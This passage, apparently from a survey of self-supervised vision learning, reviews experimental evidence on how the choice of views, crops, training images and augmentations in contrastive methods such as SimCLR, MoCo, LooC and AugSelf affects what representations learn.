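The clearest test of what the views share uses artificial videos called Colourful Moving-MNIST, in which a handwritten digit moves across a fixed photograph from STL-10. The first view was the first 10 frames. The second was a single image based on the 20th frame, in which Tian and colleagues kept some factors and redrew the others at random. After training, they froze the encoder and tested how well it could identify the digit, locate it and classify the background.

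| Factors shared by the views | Digit error | Background error | Position error (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | 16.8% | 88.6% | 13.6 |
| Background | 88.6% | 51.7% | 16.1 |
| Position | 57.9% | 87.6% | 3.95 |
| Background, digit and position | 88.8% | 56.3% | 16.2 |
| Background and digit | 88.2% | 53.9% | 16.3 |
| Background and position | 88.8% | 53.8% | 15.9 |
| Digit and position | 14.5% | 88.9% | 13.7 |
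| None (network trained with labels) | 3.4% | 45.3% | 0.93 |

Performance on each task is best when the views share only that task's factor or, for the digit task, the digit and position. If the views also share the background, error on the digit task rises from 16.8% to 88.2%, close to the 90% expected from guessing among ten digits, even though they still share the digit.

A NeurIPS reviewer of Tian and colleagues' paper suggested sharing all three factors, in the hope of a representation that would suit every task. The row with all three shows that this does not work here, because the network learns the background and almost nothing about the digit.

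Tian and colleagues suggest that the background acts as a shortcut because it carries more bits. The matching task supports this, since each view had one true partner among 128 candidates and 7 bits are enough to identify it. A digit provides at most 3.3 bits, while a choice among even 5,000 background photographs would provide about 12. Once the encoder can match backgrounds, it gains almost nothing by also representing digits. The colour-histogram shortcut in SimCLR would work the same way.

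These results also conflict with the assumptions of the InfoMin proposition. A sufficient encoder would have kept the digit whenever the views shared it, but the trained encoders did not always do so. A minimal encoder would have dropped the digit when the views shared only position, but the digit error in that case was 57.9%, far better than guessing. Perhaps an encoder has to detect a digit's strokes in order to locate it.

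### Learning the views

Tian and colleagues also trained a network to produce the views. Their generator recolours each pixel, then sends one of the three resulting channels to the first view and the other two to the second. They trained two encoders to raise the InfoNCE estimate and the generator to lower it. An unrestricted generator could minimise the estimate by outputting unrelated noise in the two views, so they made the generator invertible, which means the three channels together always determine the original pixel.

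Invertibility doesn't ensure that each view alone keeps the label information. The generator usually removed too much of what the views shared, and results varied widely between runs with identical settings. A semi-supervised version adds two classifiers, one per view, and rewards the generator when both can predict the label for a small labelled set. The table gives STL-10 accuracy for generators that start from RGB or YDbDr colour.

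| View generator | Images used to train it | From RGB | From YDbDr |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original channels) | 0 | 81.5 ± 0.2% | 86.6 ± 0.2% |
| Without labels | 100,000 | 82.4 ± 3.2% | 84.3 ± 0.5% |
| Labels only | 5,000 | 79.9 ± 1.5% | 78.5 ± 2.3% |
| Semi-supervised | 105,000 | 86.0 ± 0.6% | 87.0 ± 0.3% |

The labels-only generator did worse than using no generator, so preserving label information is not enough. The semi-supervised generator, which combined both parts of the InfoMin rule, improved on plain RGB by 4.5 points but on plain YDbDr by only 0.4, about as much as results varied between runs. The best views learned from RGB also fell slightly short of plain YDbDr, a colour space that needs no labels. With larger encoders, though, learned views consistently beat the original channels and reached 94%.

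Later view generators have had similar trouble replacing hand-designed augmentations. In *Constructive Assimilation*, Han, Han and colleagues (2023) tested ViewMaker, a network trained adversarially to make limited changes to an image's pixels. When ViewMaker supplied both views, accuracy was 83.59% on CIFAR-10, against 92.04% with SimCLR's augmentations, and 44.04% on CIFAR-100, against 70.41%.

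Generated views were more useful as an addition. Han and colleagues used an image generator to find new images about as far from the original, in a trained encoder's representation, as ordinary augmented views are. Adding one as a third view raised accuracy to 92.90% on CIFAR-10 and 72.76% on CIFAR-100. A third hand-designed view helped slightly on CIFAR-100 and hurt on CIFAR-10. By their estimate, generated and hand-designed views share about the same amount of information with the original image, so an InfoMin estimate would not distinguish them, even though the information they share is apparently different.

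### What the estimate of shared information measures

Another NeurIPS reviewer pointed out that log K − loss is the training loss with its sign reversed, plus a constant. The reverse-U curves therefore plot accuracy against training loss. A designer also has to train a model on the views to get the estimate, and could then measure the model's accuracy on the task directly.

Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues (2019) had already shown in *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning* that estimates of mutual information relate only loosely to the quality of a representation. They split images of handwritten digits into top and bottom halves, used the halves as views, and tested whether a linear classifier could identify the digit from the representation of the top half. A linear classifier given the raw pixels instead was about 85% accurate.

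Tschannen and colleagues used some encoders that were invertible. An invertible encoder loses no information, so the mutual information between the two representations stays constant throughout training, but the InfoNCE estimate and the classifier's accuracy both rose. The researchers also trained an invertible encoder to make classification as hard as possible. The classifier was less accurate with this encoder's representations than with raw pixels, even though the mutual information was as high as any encoder could achieve.

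The design of the networks mattered more than the estimate of mutual information. A more flexible score function gives a tighter bound on mutual information, but the most flexible one tested barely improved on raw pixels, while simpler ones clearly did. When two encoders of similar size were held at the same estimate, a convolutional encoder, which applies the same small filters across the whole image, did clearly better than a fully connected one. The two perform equally well, at about 94%, when trained with labels.

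In a further test, they added the same random noise to both halves of each digit, so the two views shared the noise. A network that initially output a near copy of its input became steadily harder to invert during training, apparently because it suppressed much of the noise. As with the moving digits, the encoder discarded information that the views shared.

With batches of 128, the InfoNCE estimate in these experiments could not exceed 7 bits. Tian and colleagues used 65,536 negatives in their augmentation experiments, which raises the limit to 16 bits, but nobody knows how many bits two crops of a photograph share. These limits don't refute the reverse-U curves, since the network was the same along each one. But a designer can infer little from a peak measured in estimated bits about where the peak would lie for another network.

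Researchers have since found better ways to measure and control shared information, at least in artificial data. *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (2025) applies a bias correction to InfoNCE and tests it on pairs of different images of the same handwritten digit, which share only their label. Under the InfoMin proposition, these pairs are ideal views for classifying digits. Their true mutual information is about 3.3 bits, and the method estimated 3.13 ± 0.12 bits from 16,384 pairs.

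*Multimodal Datasets with Controllable Mutual Information* (Hashmani, Pettee and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to generate pairs of realistic images that share an exactly known amount of information. The method starts from correlated random numbers and turns them into images with invertible networks, which leave the mutual information unchanged. It can also vary how the information is spread across each image without changing the total. These pairs would allow a much cleaner test of the sweet spot than log K − loss does, because the horizontal axis would show the true amount of shared information. Hashmani and colleagues write that the relationship between mutual information and performance is not fully understood.

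*Mutual Information guided Visual Contrastive Learning* (2025) reports more direct evidence that the choice of views matters. The method uses estimated mutual information to select a second patch from the same scene as an extra positive. Randomly chosen patches helped only sometimes, while selected patches helped more consistently. This supports using mutual information to choose views, but it doesn't show how much information the views should share.

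Outside image augmentation, researchers often can't adjust the views. Hashmani and colleagues give the hypothetical example of estimating a black hole's mass from a ground-based radio telescope array and a space telescope. The mass affects both sets of data, while the atmosphere disturbs only the ground-based data. Agreement between the two would be a good way to isolate the mass only if they share little else. *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* (2026) notes that when the views are given, researchers have to justify such assumptions case by case.

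### Task information that the views do not share

Most pretrained encoders are used for tasks that nobody had in mind when choosing the views. In *Rethinking Minimal Sufficient Representation in Contrastive Learning*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2022) argue that a minimal encoder is a poor goal in such cases. In their example, the picture and sound of a video share enough information to identify a person, but not enough to track an object.

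Let T be what the new task requires. Wang and colleagues prove that a minimal sufficient representation z of v1 satisfies

I(z;T) = I(v1;T) − I(v1;T|v2)

The subtracted term is the task information in v1 that v2 lacks. Any other sufficient representation contains at least as much information about T as z. For example, if the trainer redraws colour and the task is to name it, z keeps 3 − 3 = 0 bits about colour. When the task is to predict a number, each bit lost multiplies the smallest achievable squared error by four, under certain assumptions about the errors.

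The formula also assumes that a minimal representation contains only the shared information. This holds when an augmentation either preserves a property or randomises it completely. It fails in the earlier case where the trainer redraws the shape in half of the pairs. There the formula gives 0.19 bits about shape, but a minimal encoder has to keep the full bit. Many real augmentations are like this, including SimCLR's colour distortion, which skips some views. For them, the formula overstates how much information is lost.

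Since the future task is unknown, Wang and colleagues propose keeping more information about the input in general. They add a term to the training objective that rewards representations for retaining information about the view. One version trains the network to reconstruct the view from its representation, and the other pushes the representations of different inputs further apart. The table shows linear evaluation results for SimCLR with and without reconstruction.

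| Training images | Method | Same dataset | Textures | Flowers | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SimCLR | 85.76% | 29.52% | 42.81% | 92.41% |
| CIFAR-10 | With reconstruction | 85.78% | 33.67% | 54.16% | 95.84% |
| STL-10 | SimCLR | 78.74% | 39.41% | 49.41% | 80.25% |
| STL-10 | With reconstruction | 79.21% | 41.81% | 60.46% | 94.73% |
| ImageNet | SimCLR | 61.01% | 70.16% | 93.52% | 95.27% |
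| ImageNet | With reconstruction | 61.60% | 71.22% | 94.53% | 96.47% |

Adding reconstruction barely changed accuracy on the dataset used for training. It helped much more on other kinds of images, as expected from the argument, though those gains shrank to about a point when the training set was ImageNet. Object detection, which depends on local detail, also improved on the Pascal VOC photographs, from 45.5 to 48.1 in average precision. Too much weight on the reconstruction term lowered accuracy again, so the amount of input information kept also has a sweet spot.

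Results from longer training provide further support. Training SimCLR on CIFAR-10 for more epochs raised its accuracy on that dataset but lowered its average accuracy on the others. Wang and colleagues interpret this as over-fitting to the shared information.

They also tested two penalties designed to remove unshared information. Accuracy hardly changed, and they conclude that SimCLR's representation is already close to minimal. This is weaker evidence, because they chose each penalty's strength by its accuracy on the training dataset, which may favour penalties too weak to remove much. The projection-head experiments are also evidence against this conclusion, since SimCLR's backbone retained information about rotation.

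Training with labels can also narrow a representation. When Wang and colleagues added the version that pushes representations apart to a network trained with CIFAR-10 labels, its accuracy on flowers rose from 46.14% to 53.15%. The remedy therefore seems to address a general problem with training for one objective, including agreement between views. Its value for the strongest contrastive models is less certain, because Wang and colleagues lacked the computing power to reproduce SimCLR's best ImageNet results. Their baseline reached 61.01%, more than 8 points below the published 69.3%.

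## Random crops and the dependence on one-object images

Unlike colour distortion or blur, cropping can change which objects a picture shows. One crop of a living room may contain only the sofa and another only the table. In July 2020, Purushwalkam and Gupta (2020), in *Demystifying Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*, pointed out that training for agreement between these crops pushes a network to represent a sofa and a table alike. This is a problem if the network later has to tell them apart. The two views share the room but not the object, so a minimal encoder would keep only information about the room.

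Contrastive methods nevertheless recognised objects well, and Purushwalkam and Gupta considered two possible reasons. The networks might be too weak to satisfy the faulty objective fully, and so learn something useful. The other possibility, the only one they tested, was that the training images hide the fault. Most ImageNet photographs show a single object near the centre, so two crops usually contain parts of the same object.

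### Measuring what crops teach

They first measured which changes to an object leave its representation unchanged. They compared MoCo v2 and PIRL, a contrastive method that also cuts each crop into a 3 × 3 grid, with a network trained on ImageNet labels.

1. Take one number in the representation (a unit) and a category that makes up, say, 1% of the test images. Set a threshold so that the unit "fires" on 1% of all images.
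2. Collect sets of images from that category in which a chosen factor varies, such as one object seen from many angles. Find the fraction of these images on which the unit fires.
3. Divide this fraction by the unit's overall firing rate. A unit that ignores the category gets 1. A unit that fires on all of the category's images, and therefore on nothing else, gets 100.
4. Average the ten best units for each category, average over categories, and express the result as a percentage of the maximum.

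| What varies | Supervised | MoCo v2 | PIRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 80.9 | 84.2 | 84.5 |
| Viewpoint | 89.5 | 85.2 | 85.8 |
| Direction of light | 94.6 | 90.3 | 87.7 |
| Colour of light | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| Which member of the category | 66.1 | 62.5 | 53.0 |

The contrastive networks do better than the supervised one only on occlusion, which crops imitate by cutting off part of an object. They do worse on viewpoint, which crops don't change. They also do worse when one chair replaces another, as we would expect, because their loss pushes photographs of different chairs apart.

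A unit scores well only if it also stays inactive for other categories. A low score can therefore mean that the representation changes too much or that it separates categories poorly.

### Scenes, boxes and a tenth of ImageNet

To test the role of the training images, Purushwalkam and Gupta trained MoCo v2 on three sets of about 118,000 images each. The first was COCO, which shows everyday scenes with several objects each. The second contained single objects cropped from COCO using annotators' bounding boxes. The third was a random tenth of ImageNet. The table gives linear classification results. The Pascal columns show mean average precision, which is high when a classifier ranks images that contain a category above images that don't.

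| Training images | Pascal, cropped objects | Pascal, full photographs | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO scenes | 71.9 | 64.4 | 33.6% |
| COCO object boxes | 75.3 | 59.6 | 34.2% |
| Tenth of ImageNet | 73.9 | 62.3 | 38.5% |

On cropped objects, both one-object sets beat the scenes. On full photographs, the order of the two COCO sets reverses.

Purushwalkam and Gupta offer two explanations for the reversal. Objects in full Pascal photographs often appear together and against typical backgrounds, so a network that confuses sofas with televisions can still score well if most pictures contain both. The boxes also contain far fewer pixels and less variety than the full scenes.

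The result on cropped objects has a confound too, because a network trained on scenes has not seen isolated objects before the test. A further test used full Pascal photographs that contain either a table or a chair but not both. The network trained on boxes still scored higher, 74.9 to 73.6, but this lead of 1.3 points is smaller than the 3.4 points on cropped objects, and the test covers only one pair of categories. Some of the original gap probably came from the mismatch between training and test images.

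The amount of data also mattered much more than the type. MoCo v2 trained on all of ImageNet scored 90.0 on cropped objects, 16 points higher than the network trained on a tenth of it and almost the same as the supervised network's 90.1.

### Tracked regions in video

Purushwalkam and Gupta proposed video as a better source of pairs, since objects in it turn, deform and pass behind one another without any artificial alteration. They took about 118,000 frames from TrackingNet, an object-tracking video dataset. Their baseline treats every frame as a separate image. A second version pairs frames that are at least 40 frames apart. A third also pairs regions within frames. It uses an unsupervised method to propose regions that may contain objects, then tracks each region through the video using the baseline network's features.

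| Positive pairs | Pascal, cropped objects | ImageNet accuracy | Viewpoint score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crops of one frame | 70.9 | 30.3% | 81.6 |
| Two frames | 72.2 | 29.3% | 83.9 |
| Two frames, plus tracked regions | 75.9 | 36.5% | 85.0 |
| Two frames, plus annotators' tracks | 76.2 | 37.5% | 84.8 |

Pairing frames brought 2.3 of the 3.4 points gained on viewpoint. Most of the improvement in recognition came only when regions were added, which suggests that isolating objects helped recognition more than pairing frames across time did. Pairing two crops of one region within a single frame would show how much of the gain depends on video. The tracks supplement random crops, because the method still applies MoCo v2's usual augmentations to every frame and region.

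### Does contrastive learning suffer on scenes?

In *Revisiting Contrastive Methods for Unsupervised Learning of Visual Representations*, Van Gansbeke, Vandenhende and colleagues (2021) reached a more favourable conclusion about scenes. They trained MoCo v2 on 118,000 images each from ImageNet (1.7 objects per image on average), COCO (7.3) and OpenImages (8.4). The table gives linear evaluation results for six tests, of which the first three contain mostly single objects and the last three contain scenes.

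| Test | ImageNet | COCO | OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 83.1 | 77.4 | 74.0 |
| Pets | 68.9 | 62.6 | 59.3 |
| Cars | 35.9 | 33.9 | 32.2 |
| Places | 45.0 | 47.3 | 46.6 |
| SUN (scenes) | 50.0 | 53.6 | 52.3 |
| Pascal, full photographs | 75.8 | 80.9 | 75.9 |

When they then fine-tuned the networks, retraining all the weights on each new task, the differences became small. The COCO and ImageNet networks tied at 53.0 on Pascal object detection, and the COCO network led by 1.6 points at segmenting indoor scenes. The OpenImages network did worst at segmenting Pascal photographs, but it trailed the ImageNet network by only 1.0 point.

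The measurements hardly conflict with the earlier ones. Both teams used MoCo v2 with crops covering 20% to 100% of the image, and similar numbers of images. With frozen features, both found that training on COCO gave better results than training on ImageNet for full Pascal photographs, and worse results for single objects. Purushwalkam and Gupta treated the single-object test as the test that reveals the fault. Van Gansbeke and colleagues concluded that the training images should match the test images, and they gave more weight to fine-tuning, which can repair features that perform poorly when frozen.

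The two teams disagree about the cause. Van Gansbeke and colleagues measured how much pairs of crops overlap and found that the default settings rarely produce crops with no overlap, so a pair with only a sofa in one view and only a table in the other is uncommon. Because overlapping crops can still centre on different objects, the team also forced the overlap below various limits on COCO. Matching became harder, but performance on other tasks stayed stable. They suggest that even distant crops of one photograph share useful information, such as camera viewpoint, colour and shape.

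They also added small crops, each covering 5% to 14% of a COCO image, and matched each one to a large view. This raised the linear evaluation score on Pascal from 76.1 to 81.3, and requiring the small crops to overlap the large view raised it to 82.1. Their explanation is that a large view can match small crops from anywhere in the picture only if its representation describes the whole scene. If so, matching a view of a room to a crop of its sofa would encourage the network to keep information about the sofa, although the loss still pulls the representations of the sofa and the table towards the same target.

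Cole, Yang and colleagues (2021) found similar benefits from matching the training images to the test in *When Does Contrastive Visual Representation Learning Work?* They trained SimCLR on a million images each from ImageNet, Places365 (scenes), iNat21 (plants and animals) and GLC20 (images taken from above). In linear evaluation, the network trained on the same kind of image as the test did best each time. On ImageNet, the ImageNet network reached 64.4%, the iNat21 network 51.9% and the Places network 49.1%. The subjects of the photographs evidently matter as well as the number of objects, since photographs of plants and animals usually centre on one organism, yet the iNat21 network scored far below the ImageNet network.

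### Cropping around objects

Datasets differ in their subjects as well as in the number of objects per image, so changing only the crops is a better test. Mishra, Shah and colleagues (2021) did this in *Object-aware Cropping for Self-Supervised Learning*, using 212,753 OpenImages photographs with about 12 objects each. With ordinary crops, MoCo v2 reached 49.8 mean average precision in linear evaluation, 16.5 points below a supervised network. On ImageNet, the gap in accuracy was 8.7 points. BYOL, which has no negatives, did little better on the OpenImages photographs, at 50.2.

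Object-aware cropping uses an unsupervised method to propose boxes likely to contain objects. It picks a box at random and enlarges a copy by about 10% of the image size. One view is a random crop from the original box, and the other is from the enlarged copy. Both views usually contain part of the same object, and one may include some of its surroundings.

This raised MoCo v2 from 49.8 to 58.6 on the OpenImages photographs, but only from 67.5% to 68.0% on ImageNet. The contrast is the best evidence for Purushwalkam and Gupta's account, because the remedy helps most where random crops are likely to miss the object. Giving the two views separate projection heads contributed about 1.1 points, so the effect isn't due to cropping alone. The benefit shrank after fine-tuning. The new crops raised average precision from 38.2 to 39.7 for networks trained on COCO and fine-tuned to detect objects there.

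A designer might hope to avoid the problem by making random crops larger, so that both views contain nearly everything. Mishra and colleagues varied the smallest fraction of the picture that a crop may cover:

| Smallest crop | 80% | 60% | 40% | 20% | 10% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean average precision | 26.5 | 37.6 | 45.6 | 49.8 | 46.1 | 43.1 |

The best minimum crop size is 20% of the image, the same as Tian and colleagues found on ImageNet. Crops of at least 80% give by far the worst result, even though the two views can hardly show different objects. Large crops leave the network too many easy cues for matching, which harms the result more than an occasional pair of mismatched objects does.

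It is less clear how much context the views should include. Mishra and colleagues report two results for crops taken strictly inside annotators' boxes, 45.3 in one table and 58.9 in another. Adding the enlarged box gave 60.2, so including the surroundings raised the result by either 1.3 points or about 15, depending on the table.

*Mask-supervised Object-centric Representation Learning with LeJEPA* (Geusen and Konukoglu, 2026) reports the same trade-off between objects and scenes in networks trained on COCO with LeJEPA, a joint-embedding method without negatives. Taking crops from around annotated objects instead of the whole image raised ImageNet accuracy from 47.2% to 50.3%, but lowered a segmentation score on ADE20k, a dataset of scenes, from 34.3 to 32.0. It also lowered accuracy in classifying individual objects in those scenes from 42.6% to 38.8%.

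Geusen and Konukoglu avoided the trade-off by giving the network whole scenes and requiring agreement object by object. They used annotators' outlines to identify which parts of two views show the same object, and the loss compares only those parts. Their full method reached 57.4% on ImageNet and 40.3 on ADE20k segmentation. It also pastes objects into other photographs and adds a loss that separates neighbouring objects, so object-level agreement doesn't account for the whole gain. The method also relies on some of the human labelling that learning from views was meant to avoid.

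### Choosing the photographs

The designer can also keep the same cropping method and choose photographs in which any two crops are likely to share something useful. A positive pair depends on the photograph as much as on the transformation, so selecting data is implicitly part of choosing views. Developers of large image models select their training data extensively.

For *DINOv2*, Oquab and colleagues (2023) collected 1.2 billion images from the web and kept those that resembled images in existing datasets, including ImageNet, the larger ImageNet-22k, and a collection of landmarks. For large datasets, they typically retrieved the four most similar web images for each image in the dataset. The result, LVD-142M, has 142 million images. They then trained the same network on three collections for the same number of steps.

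| Training images | ImageNet | ImageNet-A (hard photographs) | iNaturalist 2018 (species) | Places205 (scenes) | ADE20k (segmentation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-22k | 85.9 | 73.5 | 81.1 | 67.0 | 46.6 |
| Random web images | 83.3 | 59.4 | 68.0 | 67.2 | 48.5 |
| LVD-142M | 85.8 | 73.9 | 82.3 | 67.6 | 47.7 |

Training on random web images lowered scores by more than 14 points on ImageNet-A and iNaturalist but hardly at all on Places205, and it gave the best segmentation. The 2021 experiments showed a similar split between objects and scenes. The method needs no labels during training, but people chose the photographs in ImageNet, and those choices affect which web images are retrieved.

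*DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) starts from about 17 billion public Instagram images. It selects 1.689 billion of them by grouping similar images and sampling the groups evenly, so that common subjects don't dominate. It then adds existing datasets and images retrieved for their similarity to chosen datasets. A tenth of the training batches contain only ImageNet photographs. Training uses two large crops and eight small ones from each image.

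In shorter training runs, the raw images gave 84.8% on ImageNet and 70.1% on iNaturalist 2021. Sampling the groups evenly gave 85.4% and 81.3%, retrieval 86.7% and 86.0%, and the full mixture 87.2% and 87.0%. Even sampling produced most of the improvement on iNaturalist although it doesn't specifically favour one-object photographs, so much of the benefit of selection there probably comes from covering more subjects.

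Tian, Hénaff and van den Oord (2021), in *Divide and Contrast*, suggested another reason for poor results on less curated images. Such collections contain many rare categories, so a contrastive loss finds fewer relevant negatives. This can't fully explain the DINOv2 results, because that model's main losses use no negatives. Van Gansbeke and colleagues also found that performance did not drop when they made some ImageNet categories much rarer than others, though they used only 118,000 images.

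With enough varied data, models can do well without using retrieval to build a training collection around ImageNet. In *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025) applied the DINOv2 method to two billion web images from MetaCLIP, a collection filtered for training on images with captions. Their networks, with 1 to 7 billion parameters, were competitive with DINOv2 on standard tests and beat it in one ADE20k segmentation test. They also beat networks trained on ImageNet alone, even at classifying ImageNet images. MetaCLIP is still a selection of images, however, and a higher share of images containing text made the networks better at reading text and charts.

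Selecting images by their similarity to test datasets has also drawn criticism. *In Pursuit of Pixel Supervision for Visual Pre-training* (2025), a paper on learning by reconstruction, argues that this "benchmark-centric" curation yields strong test results only in the short run. Its own method filters web images more lightly, keeping fewer that are easy to reconstruct and fewer that consist mainly of text. *Vision Pretraining for Dense Spatial Perception* (2026) still uses retrieval, which supplied about five sixths of its 161 million images. The collection was drawn largely from a pool of 2 billion.

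The critics also note that product pictures and text-heavy images dominate raw web data. A product picture typically shows one centred object, so random web images may fall short because they lack variety rather than because they contain too many objects. The choice of photographs still matters for recognising objects, but these comparisons don't isolate the one-object bias. A direct test would keep the subjects and their frequencies fixed and vary only the number of objects in each photograph.

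## When learned invariances remove what a task needs

Random rotation is a plausible addition to the usual augmentations because a photograph turned on its side still shows the same object. Xiao, Wang and colleagues tested it on MoCo v2 in *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning* (2020). They trained networks on ImageNet-100 with and without rotation, froze them, and trained two linear classifiers on each. One classifier named the object in an upright photograph, and the other identified which of four ways a photograph had been turned.

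| Training | Rotation task (25% by guessing) | Object task |
|---|---|---|
| MoCo | 61.1% | 81.0% |
| MoCo with random rotation | 43.3% | 79.4% |
| MoCo, both views rotated alike | 45.5% | 78.1% |
| Supervised, without rotation | 72.3% | 83.7% |

Adding rotation as an augmentation lowered accuracy on the rotation task by 17.8 points, because training then rewards the network for representing a photograph the same way at every angle. Object accuracy also fell, by 1.6 points.

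In the third row, both views of a photograph were rotated by the same random angle. The views therefore shared the angle, and a sufficient encoder would have kept it, but rotation accuracy recovered by only 2.2 points. This may be because the angle provides at most about 1.8 bits, so the photograph's content can displace it, much as the background displaced the digit in Colourful Moving-MNIST. Xiao and colleagues conclude that changing the distribution of input images does not solve the problem on its own.

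### One augmentation, different tasks

Rotation does help some tasks. In *Improving Transferability of Representations via Augmentation-Aware Self-Supervision*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2021) trained SimSiam, a joint-embedding method without negatives, on STL-10 with and without rotation. The table gives linear evaluation results.

| Downstream task | Usual augmentations | Rotation added |
|---|---|---|
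| CIFAR-100 (objects) | 54.90% | 50.24% |
| Pets | 44.90% | 41.43% |
| Indoor scenes | 39.15% | 36.39% |
| Food | 33.99% | 36.40% |
| Flowers | 59.19% | 61.77% |

Flowers and food often look much the same at any angle, while dogs and living rooms have a right way up. Colour, however, matters more for recognising flowers and food. When Lee and colleagues strengthened the colour distortion, the representation carried less information about an image's colour histogram, and accuracy on flowers and food fell. Each increase in colour distortion had improved SimCLR's accuracy on ImageNet.

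The effects also differ between categories. Zhang and Ma (2022) report in *Rethinking the Augmentation Module in Contrastive Learning* that colour distortion may help with most ImageNet categories but harms the representation of flowers, and that rotation does the reverse. An average over a dataset can therefore hide categories that an augmentation harms.

Removing one kind of information also makes a network rely more on what remains. *Why Do Self-Supervised Models Transfer?* (2021) uses this reasoning to design two specialised versions of MoCo v2. One trains only with crops and flips, so it has to rely more on colour and texture. The other trains only with colour changes, greyscale and blur, so it has to rely more on spatial information.

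Augmentations also appear to differ in kind as well as in strength. In *How Data Augmentation Shapes Neural Representations*, He, Williams and Harvey (2026) trained networks on labeled CIFAR-10 images and measured how their representations of unaltered test images changed as the training augmentations grew stronger. Different types of augmentation moved the representations in distinct directions. If the same holds without labels, a designer can't make up for the wrong augmentation by adjusting the strength of another.

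### Leave-one-out Contrastive Learning

Xiao and colleagues wanted to keep the benefits of each augmentation without losing the information it removes. Their method, Leave-one-out Contrastive Learning (LooC), trains one backbone with several projection heads. It works as follows when the two augmentations are colour distortion and rotation.

1. Make a first view of a photograph, called the query, with a random colour change and a random angle.
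2. Make three more views. One redraws both the colour change and the angle. One copies the query's angle and redraws the colour change. One copies the colour change and redraws the angle.
3. Pass all four views through the backbone, then through three heads. Each head produces its own embedding space.
4. In the first space, match the query to the view with both settings redrawn. This space becomes invariant to both augmentations.
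5. In the rotation space, match the query to the view with the same angle. The other two views of the photograph count as negatives here, along with views of other photographs, so the network has to represent the angle to find the right one. The colour space works the same way for colour changes.
6. Average the three InfoNCE losses and train everything together.

The backbone feeds all three spaces, so it has to retain both colour and angle. LooC uses the backbone's output for downstream tasks. A larger version, LooC++, gives each space its own copy of the backbone's last block and joins the outputs into one long representation.

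When rotation was the only augmentation with its own space, LooC reached 65.2% on the rotation task, better than MoCo without rotation. Its object accuracy was 80.2%, between the two MoCo results. The next table gives linear evaluation results on other tasks, including iNaturalist 2019, which has 1,010 species of plants and animals. The flower classifier had five labelled photographs per species.

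| Method | Separate spaces for | iNaturalist | Birds | Flowers | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo | None | 36.2% | 36.7% | 67.9% | 81.0% |
| LooC | Rotation | 40.0% | 38.8% | 70.1% | 80.2% |
| LooC | Colour and rotation | 44.0% | 39.6% | 70.9% | 79.2% |
| LooC++ | Colour and rotation | 46.1% | 39.3% | 68.1% | 81.2% |

The iNaturalist gains of 7.8 and 9.9 points overstate what the separate spaces contribute, because this MoCo network never trained on rotated photographs. When every method used colour distortion, rotation and texture randomisation, MoCo reached 39.5% on iNaturalist and LooC reached 41.7%. Giving MoCo several heads, without making any of them sensitive to a particular augmentation, raised its score to 43.4%, compared with 45.9% for LooC++. The separate spaces therefore add about 2 points.

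Augmentations still had side effects under LooC. Rotation raised accuracy on ObjectNet, which contains photographs of objects from unusual viewpoints, from 29.2% with MoCo to 34.2%. On artificially corrupted photographs, it lowered accuracy from 48.2% to 42.7%. Randomising textures raised accuracy on the corrupted photographs to 51.3% but hardly helped on ObjectNet.

### Predicting how two views differ

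LooC needs an extra view for every augmentation it separates. Lee and colleagues proposed a cheaper method, AugSelf, that uses only the usual two. The trainer already knows the random settings that produced each view, such as the position and size of the crop and the changes in brightness, contrast, saturation and hue. A small extra network receives the backbone's outputs for both views and predicts the difference between their settings. Training minimises

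agreement loss + λ × prediction error

where λ sets the weight of the second term. The two terms seem to conflict, since one rewards similar outputs and the other rewards outputs that reveal a difference. They can coexist because the agreement loss, as in SimCLR, acts only after the projection head. Lee and colleagues report that adding the prediction costs very little invariant information.

AugSelf raised the accuracy of SimSiam trained on STL-10 from 59.19% to 72.18% on flowers and from 33.99% to 41.58% on food. Accuracy on STL-10 itself hardly changed, from 85.19% to 85.70%. Most of the gain on flowers came from predicting the colour settings, which alone gave 71.08%. The gains were smaller for larger networks trained on ImageNet-100, where flower accuracy rose from 88.06% to 90.70%. Across both training sets, AugSelf improved SimSiam and MoCo v2 in 42 of 44 comparisons. The exceptions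 were SimSiam on cars and MoCo v2 on aircraft, both after training on ImageNet-100.

Lee and colleagues also tested whether the representation contained more colour information in general. They shuffled the red, green and blue channels of images and trained a linear classifier to identify which of the six orders each image used. Accuracy rose from 24.66% to 60.49%, although neither network had trained on shuffled channels.

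Comparisons between AugSelf and LooC are less certain, because LooC's code was not public and Lee and colleagues could not reproduce its MoCo baseline on birds and flowers. Each method's gain over its own team's baseline is a better guide than its raw score. On birds, AugSelf added 4.8 points to MoCo, while LooC added at most 3.4.

Like the remedy that Wang and colleagues proposed, AugSelf also helped a network trained with labels, raising its flower accuracy from 76.09% to 78.22%.

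### Equivariant training

A representation that keeps track of a transformation is the opposite of an invariant one, and both are cases of equivariance. Let T be a transformation, such as a quarter turn, and f the encoder. The encoder is equivariant to T if there is a fixed operation T′ on representations such that, for every image x,

f(T(x)) = T′(f(x))

If T′ leaves the representation unchanged, the encoder is invariant to T. Otherwise the representation changes in a predictable way when the image turns.

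Most methods called equivariant aim for something weaker than strict equivariance. *Understanding the Role of Equivariance in Self-supervised Learning* (2024) notes that the term generally means sensitivity to an augmentation, measured by the mutual information between the augmentation and the representation. A classifier can recognise a quarter turn from such a representation even if the turn doesn't change every image's representation by the same rule.

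Dangovski, Jing and colleagues (2021), in *Equivariant Contrastive Learning*, compared invariance with sensitivity for seven transformations. They started with SimCLR on CIFAR-10, using only crops, and added one transformation at a time. They encouraged invariance by adding the transformation to the augmentations, and sensitivity by training the network to predict it. Invariance worked better for horizontal flips and greyscale, while sensitivity worked better for rotations, vertical flips, blur, colour inversion and shuffling the four quarters of an image.

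The full method keeps the usual augmentations and adds rotation prediction. It rotates a small crop to each of four angles and trains a second head to recognise the angle. The table gives linear evaluation results on CIFAR-10.

| Treatment of rotation | SimCLR | SimSiam |
|---|---|---|
| Not used | 92.0% | 91.6% |
| Representation sensitive to it | 94.1% | 94.2% |
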